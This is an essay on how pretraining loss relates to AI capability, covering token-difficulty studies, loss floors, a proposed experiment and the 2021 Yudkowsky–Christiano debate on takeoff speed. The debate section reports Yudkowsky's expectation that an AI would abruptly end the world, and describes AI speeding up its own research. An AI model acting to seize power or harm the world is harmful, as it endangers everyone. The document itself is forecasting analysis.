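Ravanbakhsh and colleagues provide some evidence about which tokens good predictors can still learn to predict better. They sorted the tokens of recent web pages into six difficulty groups by how uncertain a separate model, OLMo-7B, was about each token. The groups stayed fixed, so a token couldn't move into an easier group as the tested models improved. They then measured how much Pythia models of the same size but with different random seeds disagreed in each group.

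They measured the models' disagreement as a difference in loss. They averaged the logarithms of the models' probabilities, rescaled the result so the probabilities added up to one, and calculated how much lower this combined prediction's loss was than the models' average loss. If all the models agree, the difference is zero.

Disagreement fell with model size in every group, but it fell more slowly on harder tokens. Hard tokens therefore made up a growing share of the disagreement as the models grew. The models used to fit these trends had 14 million to 405 million parameters, and results from a separate pair with 6.9 billion were consistent with the trends.

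This counts against the idea that hard tokens are only noise. Two models that both give a fair coin even odds gain nothing from having their predictions combined. So if combining several models' predictions lowers the loss on a token, the individual models had something left to learn about it. But we can't tell from the groups what that was. OLMo-7B might be equally uncertain about the surname of a minor official and the answer to a long multiplication, which would put both tokens in the same group.

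Disagreement also accounts for only a small part of the reducible loss, about 8% for the smallest of these models and 11% for those with 405 million parameters, using the best-fitting floor of 0.317 nats per byte. The rest consists of errors that models of the same size share, and these errors may be distributed differently across the difficulty groups.

Disagreement was also higher on chess games, formal mathematical proofs, folk tunes in written notation and strings representing molecules than on ordinary web text, in some cases several times higher. Such material is a tiny part of the web, so a model could get much better at predicting proofs with almost no change in its average loss.

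Another technique in the same work could locate more of the remaining loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues treated a stronger model's probabilities as the true ones and calculated the divergence from them to a weaker model's probabilities in each context. For example, they used Qwen2.5-72B as the reference for the smaller Qwen models. They were testing whether disagreement reveals where a model is likely to be wrong, but the same method could show which kinds of token separate a good model from a better one. It can't reveal anything the stronger model hasn't learned, which is a serious limitation for the best models.

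Henighan and colleagues tracked the loss on 1,000 whole test images, rather than on individual tokens, as the models grew. The loss fell along smooth curves of the usual form for easy and hard images alike. After what they describe as a quick inspection, they reported the same pattern for passages of text. So the gains from scale don't seem to come from a handful of special documents, though within each document they could still come from a few tokens.

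Loss that looks irreducible can still reflect a lack of ability. "Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" reports fitted floors well above zero for mathematics problems, even though each question determines its answer and the true entropy is therefore zero. All of that loss would disappear if the model could solve the problems. Pretraining text contains many similar passages, such as worked calculations and program outputs, and a fit to the average loss can't separate them from passages that are truly unpredictable.

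### Testing the question on text

The image result may not hold for text. Most of the loss on a photograph comes from fine variations in colour, which is why a caption reduces it so little. People choose words largely for their meaning, so meaning probably accounts for a larger share of the loss on text, and improvements in understanding may be easier to see in the average loss. In 2020, Henighan and colleagues couldn't estimate a floor for language, so they couldn't check whether text models kept improving close to it.

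Results from other kinds of data are mixed. Liu and colleagues trained networks on text from an artificial grammar, and the networks kept developing useful internal structure after their loss had stopped falling. In Sagawa and Kojima's chemical models, however, loss kept falling after performance on other tasks had levelled off. Pretraining therefore doesn't always keep improving models near the floor.

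A decisive experiment would have to measure separately the kinds of token that the average loss combines. Researchers could train a series of models on the same text with the same tokenizer, then test them on new passages with three kinds of marked token:

- names and facts that the passage doesn't supply
- choices between words that mean nearly the same thing
- conclusions that follow from information in the passage

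The conclusions in the passages would need to be about invented people and events, so that a model couldn't answer from memory. The researchers would also give each model unfamiliar reasoning problems before and after the same fine-tuning.

If small differences in loss near the floor reflect large differences in ability, an increasing share of each reduction in loss should come from predicting the conclusions better, and scores on the reasoning problems should keep rising. If they reflect small differences in ability, most of the reduction should come from predicting names and wording better, and the reasoning scores should level off. Researchers could run this experiment without knowing where the floor is, because it only compares the losses of different models.

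The design should also separate loss from size, which the image experiment did not. Researchers could fine-tune both checkpoints from a single large model's training run and smaller models that reached the same losses. They could also lower the loss in different ways, giving one copy of a model extra training on rare facts and another copy extra training on worked arguments until both had the same average loss on the same general text. If the second copy then reasoned much better on unfamiliar problems, the effect of a small reduction in loss on ability would depend on which tokens it came from, and a given reduction in nats would not correspond to a fixed gain in ability.

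## What loss says about the speed of AI takeoff

The same fall in loss can bring a large or small gain in ability, so a loss curve alone can't show whether AI progress is slowing or speeding up. In the table, a developer starts with Chinchilla's reducible loss of 0.25 nats per token, above a floor of 1.69, and increases compute tenfold five times. The last column is the k-performance for an ideal judge at 90% confidence.

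| Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Natural log of reducible loss | Tokens an ideal judge needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.250 | 1.940 | −1.39 | 7.0 |
| 10× | 0.176 | 1.866 | −1.74 | 10.0 |
| 100× | 0.123 | 1.813 | −2.09 | 14.3 |
| 1,000× | 0.087 | 1.777 | −2.45 | 20.3 |
| 10,000× | 0.061 | 1.751 | −2.80 | 28.9 |
| 100,000× | 0.043 | 1.733 | −3.15 | 41.2 |

Total loss falls by 0.074 nats in the first step and by 0.018 in the last, so progress seems to be slowing. The logarithm of the reducible loss falls by about 0.35 at each step, which looks like steady progress. But the judge's token count rises by 3 in the first step and by 12 in the last, so by that measure progress is accelerating. Anyone who knows the floor can calculate each of these columns from any other, so more training runs wouldn't show which one to use.

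The steady line also depends on the floor. If the floor were 1.65 and the measured losses stayed the same, the steps in the logarithm would shrink from 0.30 to 0.20, and progress would seem to slow on that axis too. The token count would still accelerate but reach only 21. The 2024 refit of the Chinchilla formula gave the floor a standard error of 0.03 nats, so an error of 0.04 is quite possible.

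### The 2021 dispute

A gradual AI takeoff would give governments and researchers time to study weaker systems and react. People who expect one often point to smooth trends in AI. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated how fast takeoff would be. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, though he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third. Doubling currently takes about 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about the debate. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI abruptly ended the world.

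Christiano said a model "gets better and more useful with each doubling" in a fairly smooth way. In his view, a sudden jump happens only if developers build the first version of a technology after it could already have had a huge effect. He thought they usually build it somewhat earlier, when it is still nearly useless, and then improve it. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and programmers working much faster well before AI transformed the world.

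Yudkowsky replied that some quantity always changes smoothly, but its effects may not. One of his examples was a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. Suppose two reactions each start with a million neutrons. After 10,000 generations, about 45 neutrons remain if each produces 0.999 new ones on average, but there are about 22 billion if each produces 1.001. On a chart of the multiplication factor, the two reactions would differ by only 0.2%. Yudkowsky also asked what the vertical axis on a graph of AI progress would be.

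Matthew Barnett brought loss into the argument in the comments, where he posted a chart of results on the Penn Treebank. He argued that GPT-3 was ahead of the trend by only a year or two of ordinary progress. Gwern replied that the loss figures alone couldn't show that a model at 0.95 bits per character would be "a laughable toy", one at 0.90 largely useless, and one at 0.80 useful. A forecaster with Barnett's chart couldn't say at what loss a model would be able to hack into computers, or how much money a further reduction of 0.01 bits would be worth. Gwern allowed one exception, that loss could show when AI had reached human level, but the Redwood experiments later undermined that too.

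Yudkowsky agreed with Gwern and compared the gradualist argument to a shell game, in which somebody points to a smooth trend in one quantity and then promises smooth change in another. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with Barnett's chart. The trend line would reach 0.62 in about 2027, but nobody knows when an AI will be able to invent superweapons.

Christiano called Yudkowsky's argument "totally bogus". He offered to make gradualist forecasts of AI revenue, the jobs AI does and scores on existing benchmarks, and asked Yudkowsky to propose something else if those were the wrong measures. He expected usefulness itself to improve smoothly because developers are trying to increase it, so his case didn't depend on loss. Gwern's objection is a good answer to arguments from the Penn Treebank alone, but it doesn't refute Christiano's broader claim.

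Later experiments partly support both sides. One commenter in 2021 expected few abilities to have a highly nonlinear relationship with perplexity, and cited a Google chatbot whose human ratings rose almost linearly as its perplexity fell. In later tests by Du and colleagues, most scores improved steadily as loss fell, but a few stayed at chance until loss reached a threshold that nobody could have predicted from a chart of Penn Treebank results.

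Edouard Harris, another commenter, pointed out that even a smooth relationship can produce surprises, because developers increase scale in large jumps. Suppose the score on some task climbs from 10% to 90% as total loss falls from 1.86 to 1.82. A developer who trained a model at every doubling of compute would have two models with scores in between, but one who went straight from 10× to 100× in the table would go from a model that almost always fails to one that almost always succeeds. Larger steps between models can therefore give people less warning, and a loss curve drawn through the finished models hides the size of those steps.

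The two men eventually found one forecast to disagree about. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This result favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two, the ratio between the forecasts. It also has little bearing on loss. Christiano had said that it was hard to make such a forecast from a trend so far in advance.

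### From text to other domains

A smooth curve for text might also be a poor guide to other kinds of work. A commenter in a separate forum thread accepted that scaling laws are important but denied that they imply a slow takeoff. If the laws depend mainly on the data and only slightly on the design of the network, then improvement could be slow and smooth on text but much faster in other domains, or on tasks that take longer.

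The evidence that improvement depends on the type of data is stronger for its speed than for its smoothness. Henighan and colleagues found the same kind of smooth curve for images, video and mathematics as for text, but the slopes differ a good deal. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold cuts the reducible loss on small images by 26%, while under the original Chinchilla constants it cuts the part of the loss on text that comes from limited model size by 54%.

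The domains that matter most for takeoff may not have a comparable loss curve. No vast archive records every step of successful research projects, so a developer who wants a model to run experiments for weeks will probably rely on reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own attempts. Another participant in the thread called this kind of data a wildcard that could interrupt gradual progress.

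A new network design could also break the trend. One commenter noted that older kinds of network do much worse than transformers, and suggested that a future design might improve on transformers by as much. Another replied that the compute needed to reach a given perplexity varied only about sixfold between GPT-3, Meta's LLaMA and three newer designs that aren't transformers. But even a sixfold saving would cut the reducible loss in the example above from 0.25 to 0.19 without any extra compute. Unlike a change in reinforcement learning, this jump would show up in the loss.

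### Compute and the calendar

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI improves over time, and a scaling law only relates loss to compute. If AI systems help design better chips and training methods, developers can move along the loss curve faster and faster even if its shape stays the same.

Christiano described how this might happen. AI might double the speed of AI research, double it again six months later, and again three months after that. Suppose the first tenfold step in the table takes a year and each later step takes half as long as the one before, with better algorithms counted as extra compute. The five steps then take 23 months instead of five years. The fall in total loss, which had seemed to be slowing, speeds up from 0.006 nats a month during the first step to 0.024 during the last, even though the scaling law is the same in both cases.

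Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how long the early stages of this process would last. Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come well before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but thought the gap might be a month, or even an hour. A participant in the later thread expected AI to improve gradually until it could do research on its own, and thought it might then jump to superintelligence within months because AI systems would think much faster than people. The law that governs pretraining is compatible with all three views. Choosing between them would require knowing how much AI speeds up research and how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

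### Intervals and breaks in trend

A forum post from 2026 argues that no existing measure of general AI capability has meaningful intervals. One extra degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but no theory guarantees that one extra unit of a benchmark score, or one fewer nat of loss, is always the same increase in capability. The post compares loss to reaction time, which also has exact units, even though someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as intelligent.

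METR's time horizons, the length of tasks that models complete half the time, have the same problem. The post gives a horizon of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this upgrade would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is a little over one doubling. The post concludes that the available measures can usually rank models, and sometimes show that one gap is much larger than another, but can't establish that progress in general is exponential. It recommends asking about specific effects, such as unemployment or computer break-ins, and describes economic measures as the least bad summary.

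A similar argument followed the claim by Schaeffer and colleagues that many abilities no longer look sudden under a different scoring rule. In a forum discussion of their paper, one commenter pointed out that a suitable transformation can make any smooth curve look straight or a straight one look abrupt. Another said that a straight version would still be extremely useful if it predicted when an ability would reach some level. A third replied that somebody has to choose the transformation before seeing the result. A forecaster who does this and then correctly predicts the next model's score has evidence for that transformation, at least on that task.

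Some claims about speed don't depend on the choice of scale. Suppose loss is falling at 0.01 nats a month and a new training method suddenly doubles that rate. If f converts loss, L, to another scale, the rate of progress on the new scale is:

rate on the new scale = f′(L) × rate at which loss changes

L is the same just before and just after the change, so f′(L) is the same too. The rate therefore doubles on every smooth scale, including the logarithm of the reducible loss and the judge's token count. A test score can be an exception, because it may start to rise suddenly when the loss crosses a threshold. But a sharp break in the loss trend is a real change in how fast models are getting better at prediction, on any of the three axes.

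Loss has an advantage over combined benchmark scores for measuring the speed of AI progress, because the test text can stay the same as models improve, as long as developers keep it out of the training data. The 2026 post suggests that the apparent acceleration in 2024 might partly reflect a change in the benchmarks, because newer ones separate reasoning models from one another more sharply.

### Which losses can be compared

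Outside researchers can't easily look for such a break in the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't publish their best models' pretraining losses on a shared public text. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 included a forecast of the model's final loss, but that loss was measured on the company's own code, which outsiders couldn't use to test other models. Outsiders usually can't measure the loss themselves either, because the products return text rather than a full set of probabilities, and post-training has altered those probabilities.

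Researchers can measure the loss of models whose parameters are public, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did for DeepSeek's models. A trend based on those models could miss a sudden change at a company that keeps its parameters private. To compare companies fairly, researchers would need all of them to report bits per byte on the same new text, with the same context length, before any post-training. Even then, a steady trend in loss wouldn't show that overall progress was steady, because loss measured this way leaves out gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

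A single developer can avoid most of these problems by testing all its models on the same text with the same tokenizer. It can also avoid choosing a vertical axis by fixing a level of loss and measuring how much compute a training run needs to reach it. This measure is relevant to one part of the takeoff question, since AI that speeds up pretraining research should make the required compute fall faster. Christiano proposed the same kind of measure for tasks in the 2021 debate, and Yudkowsky thought it would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important.

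For example, a developer might find that the compute needed to reach a loss of 1.80, which had been falling to a third of its previous value each year, fell to a ninth in a single year. AI systems might be doing more of the research, but cleaner data or a larger team could have the same effect, so the developer would have good reason to look for the cause. It could repeat the test every month with small models, although a method that saves compute at small scale may save less at large scale. It would also need to track the compute required to reach fixed scores on practical tasks, because an acceleration that came only from reinforcement learning wouldn't change the pretraining loss.
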